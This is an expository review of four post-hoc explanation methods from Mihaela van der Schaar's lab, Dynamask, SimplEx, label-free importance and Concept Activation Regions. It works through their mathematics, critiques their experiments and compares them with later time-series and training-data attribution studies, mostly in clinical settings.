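# Explanation methods from Mihaela van der Schaar's lab: Dynamask, SimplEx, label-free importance and Concept Activation Regions

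## Explaining a trained model after the fact

Explainable AI is machine learning research that tries to make the outputs of complicated models understandable to the people who use them. Much of it is post-hoc explanation, which computes additional information about why a trained model gives its outputs, without changing the model. In 2021 and 2022, Jonathan Crabbé and Mihaela van der Schaar of the University of Cambridge published four such methods, one of them with two other colleagues. The papers often discuss medicine, where a doctor may have to act on a number that a neural network produced.

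Van der Schaar's lecture slides *New frontiers in machine learning interpretability* use the example of Bob, an imaginary cancer patient. A model takes Bob's age, cancer stage, PSA status (from a blood test for prostate cancer) and other measurements, and returns a probability of 0.28 that cancer will kill him within a year. The model is a black box in the sense that its user cannot follow the calculation, even though anyone with the network's file could print every multiplication in it. In *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) put the number of operations in a typical deep model at millions to billions per prediction, too many for anyone to go through one at a time.

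We can split the model into two parts, $f = l \circ g$, where $g$ acts on the input and $l$ acts on the output of $g$. For Bob, $g$ turns his measurements $x$ into a list of numbers $h = g(x)$, called the latent representation, and $l$ turns that list into the model's output, $l(h) = 0.28$. The list may hold hundreds of numbers, none of which has a name. Training pushed these numbers towards values that made the predictions good. If two patients have nearly the same list, $l$ will give them nearly the same output, even if their measurements are very different.

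The model can be cut at different points. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) allows the cut at any hidden layer (any layer between input and output). *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues, 2021) puts it just before the last step, because its method needs $l$ to be linear.

### Glass boxes, mechanisms and the faithfulness objection

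A hospital could avoid the problem by never using a black box. Sankaran (2024), in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI*, describes the alternative, a "glass box" designed to be easy to describe and alter, such as a linear formula with few nonzero coefficients. Sankaran retells a 2015 case in which Rich Caruana and colleagues had built a model to help a hospital decide which pneumonia patients to admit. The model associated asthma with a lower risk of death. Asthmatic patients in the hospital's records did die less often, but only because doctors had treated them more aggressively, so using the association to send asthmatics home would have put them in danger. Because the model was editable, its developers could remove the association before anyone used it.

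The usual argument for post-hoc explanation is that glass-box models are less accurate than black boxes. Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues say this is often true. Imrie, Davis and van der Schaar are more cautious in their 2023 review, *Multiple stakeholders drive diverse interpretability requirements for machine learning in healthcare*. They say black boxes are standard for images and language, but their advantage elsewhere is far from universal. The Concept Activation Regions paper has a better argument. Some networks build human concepts into their architecture, so the developer must choose the concepts before training. If nobody understands the problem yet, the developer can't know which concepts to choose, and it makes more sense to train the network first and look for concepts afterwards.

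Mechanistic interpretability also starts from a trained network, but it studies which internal activations carry which information and how they combine to produce the output. It aims for a stricter kind of understanding. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software library for explaining language models, describes success as a person being able to simulate the model by predicting its internal concepts from the input and its output from those concepts. The boundary with post-hoc explanation is blurred. Poché and colleagues split their models into a feature extractor and a predictor, corresponding to $g$ and $l$, and count the analysis of concepts in activations as part of mechanistic interpretability.

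The usual objection to post-hoc explanations is that they can be plausible without being faithful, meaning that they don't reflect what the model computes. A separate procedure produces the explanation, and nothing guarantees that its output matches what the network does. If a method highlights Bob's cancer stage, his doctor will find the explanation plausible even if the network relied on something else. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) says that post-hoc methods struggle to be faithful. *The Future of Human-Centric Explainable Artificial Intelligence is not Post-Hoc Explanations* (Swamy, Frej and Käser, 2025) also argues against relying on them. Imrie and colleagues, who defend post-hoc methods, concede that none of them captures precisely how a model works and that different methods have led to different conclusions about the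 same model.

Poché and colleagues sketch an example of how plausible explanations can mislead. A practitioner is debugging a classifier of emotions in text. The highlighted words look sensible, yet several predictions are wrong because two data sources number the emotions differently. The highlights may well be accurate, but their plausibility is no evidence that the system works.

An explanation built into a network can still be unfaithful to how the network makes its predictions. Some networks compute attention weights as part of each prediction, and people read these as importance scores. *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021) cites a 2019 result by Jain and Wallace that the weights can change a great deal while the predictions stay the same. Ji and colleagues warn that a network with a dedicated structure for feature contributions may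 still learn spurious correlations in that structure unless its designers add constraints. Each method's faithfulness therefore needs testing, whether the explanation is built in or produced after training.

### Features, examples and concepts

Imrie and colleagues sort post-hoc explanations into five classes. The four methods by Crabbé and van der Schaar use three of them: explanation by features, by examples and by concepts. (The remaining two are counterfactuals, which alter a patient's data until the prediction changes, and simpler stand-in models.)

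A feature-based explanation identifies which of Bob's measurements drove the 0.28. It gives each part of the input a score, called feature importance, saliency or attribution. Some methods compute the scores from gradients, and others do so by perturbing the input and measuring how the output changes. According to Imrie and colleagues, one general weakness is that separate scores do not show when features act jointly, as they often do.

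Explanations by example show the doctor which earlier patients the model treats as similar to Bob. If the doctor thinks the patients are not alike, the model's logic may be flawed. If its predictions for those earlier patients were wrong, its prediction for Bob deserves less trust. The examples alone don't show why the model groups the patients together.

Concept-based methods can test whether a model represents something like a patient's frailty, even when no column in the data records it. The user collects cases that show the concept and cases that do not, then tests whether the latent representations of the two groups differ. This is especially useful for images, where a single pixel has little meaning on its own. But the user has to think of the concept, and according to Imrie and colleagues, these methods generally do not account for how much each concept contributes to a prediction.

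Crabbé is first author of all four papers. Dynamask, which scores the inputs of a time series, appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2021. SimplEx, which rebuilds a prediction from known examples, appeared at NeurIPS later that year, with Zhaozhi Qian and Fergus Imrie as co-authors. Label-free explainability, which uses both features and examples to explain models whose outputs have no labels, appeared at ICML 2022. Concept Activation Regions, which locate human concepts in latent space, appeared at NeurIPS 2022.

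### Integrated Gradients

Much of this work builds on Integrated Gradients, a feature method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017. SimplEx generalises it, and label-free importance can use it. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly. A gradient taken only at Bob's own values can mislead. Once a risk has levelled off near its maximum, pushing a measurement further barely changes the risk, so the gradient is close to zero even if that measurement drove the risk up.

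Integrated Gradients therefore starts from a baseline input $\bar{x}$, such as a black image or an average patient, moves in a straight line to the actual input $x$, and adds up the gradients on the way. The score of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(\bar{x} + t\,(x - \bar{x})\bigr)\,dt .$$

Here $t$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average gradient along the line, and the factor in front is the feature's change from baseline to input.

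For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, with input $(2, 3)$ and baseline $(0, 0)$, the points on the line from the baseline to the input are $(2t, 3t)$. The derivative of $f$ with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which equals $3t$ on the line, so the score of $x_1$ is $2\int_0^1 3t\,dt = 3$. The derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1 = 2t$, so the score of $x_2$ is $3\int_0^1 2t\,dt = 3$. The scores sum to 6, which is the output. Multiplying each coordinate by its derivative at $(2, 3)$ would give scores of 6 and 6, which sum to twice the output.

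This summing property is called completeness. In general, the scores add up to the model's output minus a constant. For Integrated Gradients, the constant is the model's output at the baseline, $f(\bar{x})$, which is zero in the example. If the baseline were instead an average patient with a risk of 0.10, the scores of Bob's measurements would have to sum to 0.18. Other feature methods also have this property, but with different constants. For SHAP, which divides credit by a rule from game theory, Crabbé and van der Schaar's label-free paper gives the constant as the average prediction.

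Completeness guarantees only that the scores sum to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and the baseline. The function $1.5x_1 + x_2$ also yields scores of 3 and 3 at the same input and baseline, although its two features do not interact, so the scores cannot distinguish it from the product. The scores also depend on the baseline, which someone has to choose. With a baseline of $(0, 3)$, the scores for the product still sum to 6 but become 6 and 0, because $x_2$ no longer differs from its baseline value.

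### Van der Schaar's case for explanations, and the turn to equations

In *Interpretability*, a post from her lab in spring 2020, van der Schaar begins her argument for explanations with a clinician who would rather use an older, less accurate model that he trusted than a newer one that he could not understand. She sympathises, saying that if a model moved one patient ahead of another for a heart transplant, she would want to know why. She adds that researchers learn nothing new from an accurate prediction alone, and that without an explanation patients have little basis for informed consent.

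The 2023 review with Imrie and Davis surveys what different groups need from explanations. Developers want to catch shortcuts, where a model relies on a spurious pattern in its training data. Medical researchers may care about the relations between features even if no hospital uses the model. Regulators sometimes restrict the form of the model. For example, the American Joint Committee on Cancer requires explicit risk equations. Clinicians need to understand both the model in general and its prediction for a particular patient, and patients want to know what they could change. No single type of explanation meets all these needs, and the review criticizes medicine for mostly adopting feature-based explanations.

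The review also responds to a well-known criticism by Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues, who argued that explanations of individual predictions offer "false hope" and warned against requiring explainability for clinical use. Imrie and colleagues accept the warning but still expect the methods to help. Their most concrete evidence is a study of tuberculosis diagnosis from chest X-rays, in which 10 of 13 physicians were more accurate with explainable AI than without it. The group is small, and the comparison as they report it does not separate the benefit of the explanation from the benefit of having the AI's prediction.

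By 2022 van der Schaar wanted more than post-hoc explanation. AIhub's *Insights in medicine with Mihaela van der Schaar* (2022) reports on a talk in which she said clinicians had asked for explanations by features and examples, including for data that change over time; explanations that refer to patients they choose; and the governing equations of medicine. Dynamask and SimplEx fit the first two requests. She emphasized the equations most, and argued that methods will become concise, general and transparent only once researchers have distilled the laws of medicine into them.

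Van der Schaar's slides compare models that predict five-year survival in breast cancer. They are scored by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome above one who does not. PREDICT, an existing clinical tool, scored 0.75, and a machine learning system from her lab scored 0.84. The lab then fitted an explicit formula to that system's predictions. The formula scored 0.83, so on this task transparency lowered the AUC only slightly. If a hospital uses the formula to explain the black box, the formula is another approximation, open to the same doubts about faithfulness. Those doubts don't arise if the hospital uses the formula in place of the black box, because the formula is then the model itself.

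The lab's emphasis has since moved toward equations and other transparent models, an interest older than the four papers. A van der Schaar Lab page on equation discovery lists methods from 2019 and 2020 for turning black boxes into formulas, the later one with Crabbé as first author. The methods it lists from 2022 to 2024 mostly learn equations or other transparent models directly from data. The van der Schaar Lab's *ICML 2026* (2026) describes eleven of the lab's new papers, and none of them explains an existing black box in the manner of Dynamask or SimplEx. One searches for equations that describe biological mechanisms, and another builds short checklists for clinical scoring. The van der Schaar Lab's *What do we mean with "Interpretable ML"?* still lists feature importance, similarity and concepts alongside transparent equations.

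Van der Schaar's 2020 post said the lab was "very close to solving the problem of interpretability", which was too optimistic, given how much she was still asking for two years later. Lahav, Mastronarde and van der Schaar (2018) had objected that researchers assumed, without testing it, that people can understand linear models and decision trees. One could also ask whether people can understand an equation with seven clinical variables.

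## Dynamask: which inputs mattered, and when

Hospital records are often time series, with measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure repeated hour after hour. An explanation of a prediction from such a record should identify which measurements mattered and when. A general method such as Integrated Gradients can do this by treating each measurement at each hour as a separate feature. Crabbé and van der Schaar objected that this ignores the order of the measurements, and they built Dynamask to take that order into account.

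The Dynamask paper gives the example of a toy model that tracks the price of a security. It recommends selling just after a local maximum, buying just after a local minimum, and waiting otherwise. Suppose the last three prices are 10, 12 and 11. The model recommends selling, because the 12 is higher than the prices on either side. Replacing the 12 with a fixed baseline of 0 is a poor test of whether the peak mattered, because it turns the peak into a crash and the model recommends buying. Dynamask instead replaces the price with a value computed from neighbouring times, such as the average of the three prices. That average is 11, so the series becomes 10, 11 and 11. The peak is gone, and the model recommends waiting.

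Time series also have many inputs. Explaining one prediction from a record of 31 features over 48 hours takes 1,488 scores, and a doctor can't read that many unless most are close to zero.

### Fitting a mask

A mask is a table of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each feature at each time step, where 1 means important. It controls how much of each input survives. In the simplest version, Dynamask replaces the value $x_{t,i}$ of feature $i$ at time $t$ with

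$$\tilde{x}_{t,i} = m_{t,i}\,x_{t,i} + (1 - m_{t,i})\,\mu_{t,i},$$

where $m_{t,i}$ is the mask entry and $\mu_{t,i}$ is the feature's average over a window around time $t$. An entry of 1 leaves the value alone, and an entry of 0 replaces it with the average. An entry of 0.5 would turn the price of 12 into 11.5, which is still a peak. Another version averages only past values, for forecasting problems where the future is unknown. A third uses a Gaussian blur, a weighted average in which nearby times count most, and the blur widens as the mask entry falls.

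Every entry starts at 0.5. In each round, the algorithm perturbs the input according to the current mask, runs the black box on the result, and measures how far the output has moved. It then adjusts the mask by gradient descent, changing each entry slightly in the direction that reduces a loss, and clips any entry that leaves the range from 0 to 1. After about 1,000 rounds there is one mask, for one prediction. The loss is

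$$\mathcal{L}_e(M) + \lambda_a \mathcal{L}_a(M) + \lambda_c \mathcal{L}_c(M).$$

The prediction error $\mathcal{L}_e$ compares the black box's outputs on the original and perturbed inputs, using the squared difference for numerical outputs and cross-entropy for classes. Minimising this error alone would favour a mask of all ones, which perturbs nothing.

The area term prevents that. The user picks a fraction $a$ of the inputs to highlight, and the term is

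$$\mathcal{L}_a(M) = \lVert \mathrm{vecsort}(M) - r_a \rVert^2 .$$

Here $\mathrm{vecsort}$ lists the mask entries from lowest to highest, and $r_a$ is a list of the same length, with zeros followed by ones, where $a$ is the fraction of ones. For a mask with entries 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 and $a = 1/4$, the target is 0, 0, 0, 1 and the penalty is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.36 + 0.01 = 0.42. Most of the penalty comes from the 0.6, which is far from both 0 and 1. The weight $\lambda_a$ typically grows a thousandfold during fitting, so the early rounds find the inputs that matter and the later ones push every entry towards 0 or 1.

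The last term, $\mathcal{L}_c(M) = \sum_{t,i} |m_{t+1,i} - m_{t,i}|$, penalises jumps in importance from one time step to the next. It is optional, and Crabbé and van der Schaar switched it off in two of their three experiments.

Usually nobody knows in advance how many inputs matter. One can then fit masks for several areas and keep the smallest area whose error stays below a threshold $\varepsilon$:

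$$a^* = \min\{a : \mathcal{L}_e(M_a^*) < \varepsilon\},$$

where $M_a^*$ is the best mask of area $a$. The mask with area $a^*$ is the extremal mask. In one experiment this took eleven fits and about 50 seconds per prediction.

### Mask information and entropy

Crabbé and van der Schaar treat a mask entry as if it were the probability that the input is important, and borrow two measures from information theory. For a set $A$ of inputs, the mask information and the mask entropy are

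$$I_M(A) = -\sum_{(t,i)\in A} \ln(1 - m_{t,i}),$$

$$S_M(A) = \sum_{(t,i)\in A} h(m_{t,i}), \quad\text{where } h(p) = p\ln\frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1}{1-p}.$$

Information rises as entries approach 1. Entropy is highest when entries are near 0.5 and zero when every entry is exactly 0 or 1.

Two masks over ten inputs can have almost the same information but very different entropies. A mask with three entries of 0.9 and seven of 0 has information $3 \times 2.30 \approx 6.9$ and entropy 0.98. A mask with ten entries of 0.5 has information $10 \times 0.69 \approx 6.9$ and entropy 6.93. The mask with lower entropy is easier to read because it picks out three inputs, while the other gives all ten the same value.

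Neither information nor entropy depends on whether the mask highlights the right inputs. A mask that gives high values to three irrelevant inputs has the same entropy over the ten inputs as one that gives the same values to the correct three. Information also has no upper limit. A single entry of 0.999999 contributes 13.8, twice as much as three entries of 0.9 together.

### The three experiments

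In the first experiment, the model was a formula that Crabbé and van der Schaar wrote, so they knew which inputs mattered. At certain times the formula added up the squares of certain features, and at all other times it returned zero. Only 125 of the 2,500 inputs affected the output. The experiment had two versions, one in which few features mattered and one in which few time steps did. Every method had a precision (the share of highlighted inputs that matter) of at least 0.99. Dynamask's recall (the share of important inputs that a method highlights) was 0.58 and 0.68 in the two versions, while the four other methods scored between 0.14 and 0.16.

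The recall gap is weak evidence for Crabbé and van der Schaar's conclusion that Dynamask finds more of the important inputs. They average recall over all thresholds between 0 and 1, which gives the mean score of the truly important inputs. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives each important input in this formula a score equal to its square and each irrelevant input a score of exactly zero, so it separates the two groups perfectly. But when the largest score is rescaled to 1, the average important input scores only about an eighth, because a few squares are much larger than the rest. That is close to the 0.14 in the experiment. Much of the gap therefore comes from Dynamask pushing its scores towards 1. The search for the best mask also stopped at an area of 5%, exactly the true share of important inputs. Crabbé and van der Schaar justified this limit by noting that the error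 generally stopped falling near that point, which a user could see without knowing the true share.

The second experiment used a real black box, a recurrent neural network, on artificial data. A hidden Markov model, a random process that switches between two unseen states, generated three features over 200 time steps. The label depended on the second feature in one state and on the third in the other, so one input in three was important. Dynamask marked 32% of inputs as important, and Integrated Gradients marked 87%. Dynamask had higher precision than Integrated Gradients (0.88 against 0.56) but lower recall (0.70 against 0.78).

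Two other measures, AUROC and AUPRC, depend only on how a method ranks the inputs, so moving the scores closer to 1 without reordering them cannot improve either. Dynamask was modestly ahead of Integrated Gradients on both. Its AUROC, the chance that an important input outranks an irrelevant one, was 0.93 against 0.91. Its AUPRC, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, was 0.85 against 0.79. Dynamask's mask information was about 45 times that of Integrated Gradients, mostly because the area term trains the mask to be nearly binary.

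On the same data, Crabbé and van der Schaar compared masks fitted with the Gaussian blur and the two moving averages. Any two of them agreed on 80% to 85% of inputs. Two random masks that each select a third of the inputs would agree on 56%, so the choice of perturbation affects the mask somewhat but isn't the main influence on it.

The third experiment used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. A recurrent network estimated each patient's risk of death from 48 hours of data on 31 features. Nobody knows which inputs mattered to the network, so the test replaced each input that a method ranked highly with its feature's average over the 48 hours, and measured how much the prediction changed. Replacing the inputs that Dynamask selected changed the prediction most, although the replacements rarely flipped it between death and survival.

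Dynamask had a large advantage in this test. For the clinical data, Crabbé and van der Schaar fitted the masks in reverse, looking for the inputs whose perturbation shifts the prediction most. The perturbation was a moving average whose window reached 48 hours in each direction, covering the whole record. Unlike the other methods, Dynamask was optimised for nearly the same operation that the test applied. The result shows that the optimisation works, but not that the selected inputs would still matter most under another kind of replacement.

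Crabbé and van der Schaar called for more sophisticated consistency tests for time series, like those that already existed for image classifiers. One of those tests scrambles a network's weights and checks that its saliency maps change.

### Clinical use and later comparisons

*Multimodal Interpretable Data-Driven Models for Early Prediction of Antimicrobial Multidrug Resistance* (Martínez-Agüero, Marques and colleagues, 2024) applied Dynamask to 3,158 intensive-care stays at a hospital in Fuenlabrada, near Madrid. The paper's network predicted whether a patient would acquire bacteria that resist several antibiotics. Dynamask gave high scores to mechanical ventilation and to the number of other patients on the ward with resistant bacteria. Two networks with built-in attention scores highlighted the same two variables, and the hospital's clinicians found them consistent with the medical literature.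 This agreement makes it likely that the variables carry a real signal. It is less useful for checking whether Dynamask correctly identifies when an input mattered during one patient's stay, which is its particular strength, because the comparison used heatmaps for the patients as a group.

*Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (Enguehard, 2023) questions Dynamask's replacement values. It considers a series with regular spikes, where only the last, larger one might matter. Blurring an ordinary spike changes the input a great deal, so a method may wrongly call that spike important. Another ordinary spike would be a better replacement, but it is further away in time. Enguehard's method, Extrmask, trains a neural network to produce the replacement along with the mask, and penalises replacements far from zero so that the network can't just copy the input. It also drops the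 area term, because finding a suitable area means fitting many masks.

A replacement can also fail by producing a series unlike any in the training data, for which the model's output may mean little. *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds that a blurred value may stay so close to the original that it still reveals the class. Its method, ContraLSP, learns replacements that resemble examples in the data that differ from the one being explained.

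Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, found that testing an explanation method by removing many inputs at once can hide opposing effects. Suppose one input raises a predicted risk by 0.2 and another lowers it by 0.2. Removing both together leaves the prediction unchanged, so a method that correctly identified them gets no credit. Their cumulative test instead removes inputs one at a time, from the highest score down, and adds up the size of each change. On MIMIC-III, removing 20% of the inputs at once changed 2.6% of predictions, whether Dynamask or Integrated Gradients chose the inputs. Under the cumulative test with 50 inputs, Integrated Gradients scored more than six times as high as Dynamask. ContraLSP, which had done well under the older test, scored only 0.013.

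*Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) extends the comparison to forecasting. Its score is the effect of removing the selected inputs minus the error that remains when only those inputs are kept. Plain occlusion removes inputs and measures how the output changes. On data from electricity transformers, it scored 0.820, well above both learned masks.

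The table sets Dynamask beside Integrated Gradients and Extrmask in five of these comparisons. Higher is better in every row.

| Comparison | Data and measure | Dynamask | Integrated Gradients | Extrmask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crabbé and van der Schaar | Hidden Markov data, precision | 0.88 | 0.56 | – |
| Enguehard | Hidden Markov data, precision | 0.711 | 0.918 | 0.885 |
| Liu and colleagues | Known formula, few time steps, recall | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
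| Jang and colleagues | MIMIC-III, cumulative change | 0.052 | 0.342 | 0.204 |
| *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* | Electricity transformers, removal minus retention | 0.310 | 0.567 | 0.292 |

The first two rows use nominally the same data and measure, but the order of Dynamask and Integrated Gradients reverses. In Jang and colleagues' rerun of that experiment, Dynamask's precision fell further, to 0.335. Precision and recall averaged over thresholds depend on how each method's scores are scaled, so differences in implementation may explain much of the disagreement. Whatever the cause, Dynamask's original lead over Integrated Gradients is not a stable finding.

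The cumulative test has its own bias. The MIMIC-III figures in the table come from replacing inputs with zero, which is also the usual baseline for Integrated Gradients. When inputs are replaced with averages instead, the score for Integrated Gradients falls by about half, from 0.342 to 0.172. In a related test that replaced 10% of the inputs with averages, Integrated Gradients still scored higher than Extrmask, 0.243 to 0.154. *GRAIL* (2026), which also includes Dynamask among its baselines, tests each method both by replacing inputs with neutral values and by regenerating realistic data. This is a sensible precaution, since a method that scores best on both tests is less likely to have done so because of the choice of replacement.

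Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, argue that highlighting inputs isn't enough, because it doesn't show that altering them would change the model's decision. Their method, TimeX++, produces a mask and then searches for a realistic change to the highlighted inputs alone that flips the prediction. This is more practical for a doctor than a heatmap, but the altered record shows only what would change the model's output, not what would help the patient.

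### Frequencies and clinical patterns

A mask over time steps works poorly when the important information is a rhythm. For example, a classifier of sleep recordings may rely on brain waves of a certain frequency. If that frequency is present throughout the recording, mixed with others, no selection of time steps can isolate it. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues, 2026) therefore converts the signal into a table of strengths at each time and frequency, masks the table, converts the result back into a signal, and runs the classifier on it.

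Like Dynamask's, their loss combines a prediction error, a penalty for highlighting more than a chosen share of the table, and a penalty on jumps, now along both time and frequency. A new term penalizes highlighting places where the signal has almost no energy, since importance there is hard to interpret and often comes from noise. On artificial data, the method was less likely than the other methods to highlight spurious features. On two real data sets, no method was best on every criterion.

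Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, move further from Dynamask. They object that scores for each measurement at each hour must be recomputed for every patient and never add up to a clinical pattern. They instead use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a dictionary of patterns and reconstructs a model's latent representations from a few of them at a time. Researchers had already used such networks to analyze the activations of language models. The dictionary contains 1,280 patterns shared across all patients, each with up to four time windows and a short list of variables. Patterns linked to high mortality included respiratory failure and shock that required drugs to maintain blood pressure. A separate component selects the patterns that drive each prediction.

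Yeo and colleagues tested this on five models trained on intensive-care records from MIMIC-III and its successor, MIMIC-IV. They replaced the measurements each method ranked highest with the patient's nearest other reading of the same variable, and recorded how much the predictions changed. Their own method came first on four of the five models. Dynamask scored between 0.012 and 0.034, below Integrated Gradients on all five but above random selection. The researchers also used a standard severity score to check whether the highlighted measurements coincided with signs of organ failure. Dynamask did no better than chance on this test, with an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.51. It may have done poorly partly because it assumes regular measurements, and these records are sparse and irregular.

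The new method has an advantage in the removal test similar to the one Dynamask had in 2021, because its selector learns to choose patterns that preserve the prediction when kept and change it when dropped. But training for the test doesn't explain the whole result, because the score was only 0.038 when Yeo and colleagues applied the same selection objective directly to a model's hidden states, without the dictionary.

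Four clinicians rated the plausibility of a sample of 30 pattern labels written by a language model, giving averages between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5. In a comparison of written explanations, most of the clinicians and a language-model judge preferred those based on the dictionary to those based on Integrated Gradients for clinical reasoning and usefulness, but the two were nearly tied on faithfulness. Without the labels, the dictionary-based explanations no longer had a clear advantage.

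## SimplEx and label-free importance: explaining a model's internal representation

Dynamask scores a patient's measurements, but a doctor may find it easier to judge a prediction by comparing the patient with others whose outcomes she knows. SimplEx makes that comparison inside the model by rebuilding the patient's latent representation, $h = g(x)$, as a mixture of other patients' representations. The user chooses these other patients, called the corpus, and they need not come from the model's training data.

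### Rebuilding a patient from a corpus

SimplEx assumes that the last hidden layer maps linearly to the output, because a linear map preserves mixtures. If a representation lies halfway between two others, its output lies halfway between their outputs. Mixing the patients' raw measurements would not work, because the network as a whole is not linear. In a classifier, the rule holds for the scores that the network computes just before it converts them into probabilities, so Bob's risk of 0.28 need not be the weighted average of the corpus patients' risks.

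Given the corpus representations $h^1, \dots, h^C$, SimplEx searches for the mixture

$$\hat{h} = \sum_{c=1}^{C} w^c h^c, \qquad w^c \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{c=1}^{C} w^c = 1,$$

that lies closest to $h$. The remaining distance, $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert$, is the corpus residual.

Suppose that each representation is a pair of numbers $(x, y)$, that the model's output is $x + y$, and that the corpus patients are at (0,0), (4,0) and (0,4). Their mixtures fill a triangle. A new patient at (1,2) is inside it, with weights 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 and a residual of 0. Applying these weights to the corpus outputs of 0, 4 and 4 gives 3, the same as the model's output. A patient at (3,3) is outside the triangle. The closest mixture is (2,2), with a residual of 1.41, and it gives an output of 4 instead of the model's 6. In general, the output error can't exceed the residual times the largest factor by which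 the linear map from representation to output stretches a distance. That factor is also 1.41 here, so the maximum possible error is 2, which is the error for this patient.

The weights need not be unique. If the corpus also contains (2,2), a patient at (3,1) can be written as three quarters of (4,0) plus one quarter of (0,4), or as half of (4,0) plus half of (2,2). Both mixtures are exact, but the doctor would see different patients in each. Crabbé and colleagues prove that the weights are unique if the corpus contains no redundancy of this kind, which means the corpus can have at most one more example than the representation has numbers. Their main experiments exceed this limit, with representations of 50 numbers and corpora of 100 patients or 1,000 images.

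SimplEx also scores the features of each corpus patient. It does this with Integrated Jacobians, which are Integrated Gradients applied to the representation instead of the output:

$$j_i^c = (x_i^c - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}\bigl(\bar{x} + t\,(x^c - \bar{x})\bigr)\,dt .$$

The result is a vector that gives feature $i$'s contribution to the shift in latent space as the input moves from the baseline $\bar{x}$ to corpus patient $c$. SimplEx keeps only the part of this vector that points from the baseline towards the new patient. If the new patient lies at (4,0) relative to the baseline in latent space and the feature shifts the corpus patient by (1,3), the score is 1/4, because the shift covers 1 of the 4 units towards the new patient and the perpendicular 3 is ignored. When the residual is zero, the scores, each multiplied by its corpus patient's weight, sum to 1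 over all features and corpus patients.

### Tests on patients, digits and clinicians

Crabbé and colleagues trained one network to predict death from prostate cancer, using American records, and another to recognise MNIST handwritten digits. They scored the reconstructions by R², which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than the average of the test cases. On both data sets, SimplEx came close to 1 for representations and outputs with about five contributing examples. This small number is more informative than SimplEx's advantage over averages of the nearest neighbours, which was expected because those averages are themselves mixtures of corpus examples and SimplEx searches all mixtures for the closest.

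Another baseline used the representer theorem, which splits a network's output into contributions from its training examples. Its R² was far below zero, but Crabbé and colleagues say they ran it outside its assumptions. The theorem requires the whole training set, but they used a sample. It also requires a network trained to a point where the gradient is zero. The comparison is therefore little evidence of how well the theorem works when used as intended.

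The residual can also flag unfamiliar patients. Crabbé and colleagues mixed 100 American and 100 British patients and ranked them by residual, using a corpus of American patients. British patients tended to come first, and SimplEx found them more efficiently than the nearest-neighbour methods. It had no such advantage in picking out EMNIST handwritten letters from among digits.

A prediction can be wrong even when the residual is small. In one case in the paper, the network misclassified a British patient although it had correctly classified all the similar Americans in the explanation. With a British corpus, the network had also misclassified the most relevant patient, which would have warned the doctor. This is a good argument for a local corpus, but it rests on one hand-picked case, and the paper doesn't report how often such warnings are correct.

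Crabbé and colleagues also showed 10 clinicians one explanation. The model predicted that a patient called Joe would die of prostate cancer, and SimplEx represented him as a mixture of two other patients, 66% Bill, who had died of it, and 34% Max, who had survived. Nine clinicians agreed that it matters which features make two patients more or less alike, and six agreed that the weights matter. The paper presents the freedom to choose the corpus as a main advantage of SimplEx, but only four clinicians agreed that they should have this freedom, and five disagreed. Crabbé and colleagues answer that it does no harm to those who don't want it. Six clinicians would have doubted the prediction for Joe if Bill had not died of his cancer. These are opinions about one example, and nobody tested whether the explanation helped clinicians catch a wrong prediction.

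### Resemblance and cause

Joe's explanation shows that the model represents him much as it represents Bill. It does not show that Bill's record taught the model to predict Joe's death, and Bill may never have been in the training data. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted to deep learning in 2017, address the causal question. They estimate how the model's loss on Joe would change if its developers removed one training example and retrained. Retraining once for every example would cost too much, so the method uses an approximation:

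$$\Delta L \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla L(z)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z^n).$$

Here $z$ is the test case, $z^n$ is one of $N$ training examples, $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. A positive value means that removing the example would make the model worse on the test case.

A training record can easily resemble the record being explained without having much influence on the model. If the training data held two copies of Bill's record, each would resemble Joe's as much as before, but removing one would change little because the other would remain. Crabbé and colleagues tried using influence scores as mixture weights on MNIST and got poor reconstructions. Influence functions were not designed for reconstruction, so this result does not count against them.

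Researchers now ask the same causal question about language models, under the name training-data attribution. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned language models. Some use gradients to estimate the effect of training on a document, while others rank documents by how close their representations are to that of the test case. Gradient-based rankings had a negligible correlation with rankings based on text embeddings. Gradient scores were also at most 65% accurate at predicting which of two documents a method from another family would rank higher, where guessing gives 50%. The same limit held when other families' scores were used to predict gradient-based rankings. A search for similar examples is therefore not a reliable way for a developer to find out what a model learned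 from.

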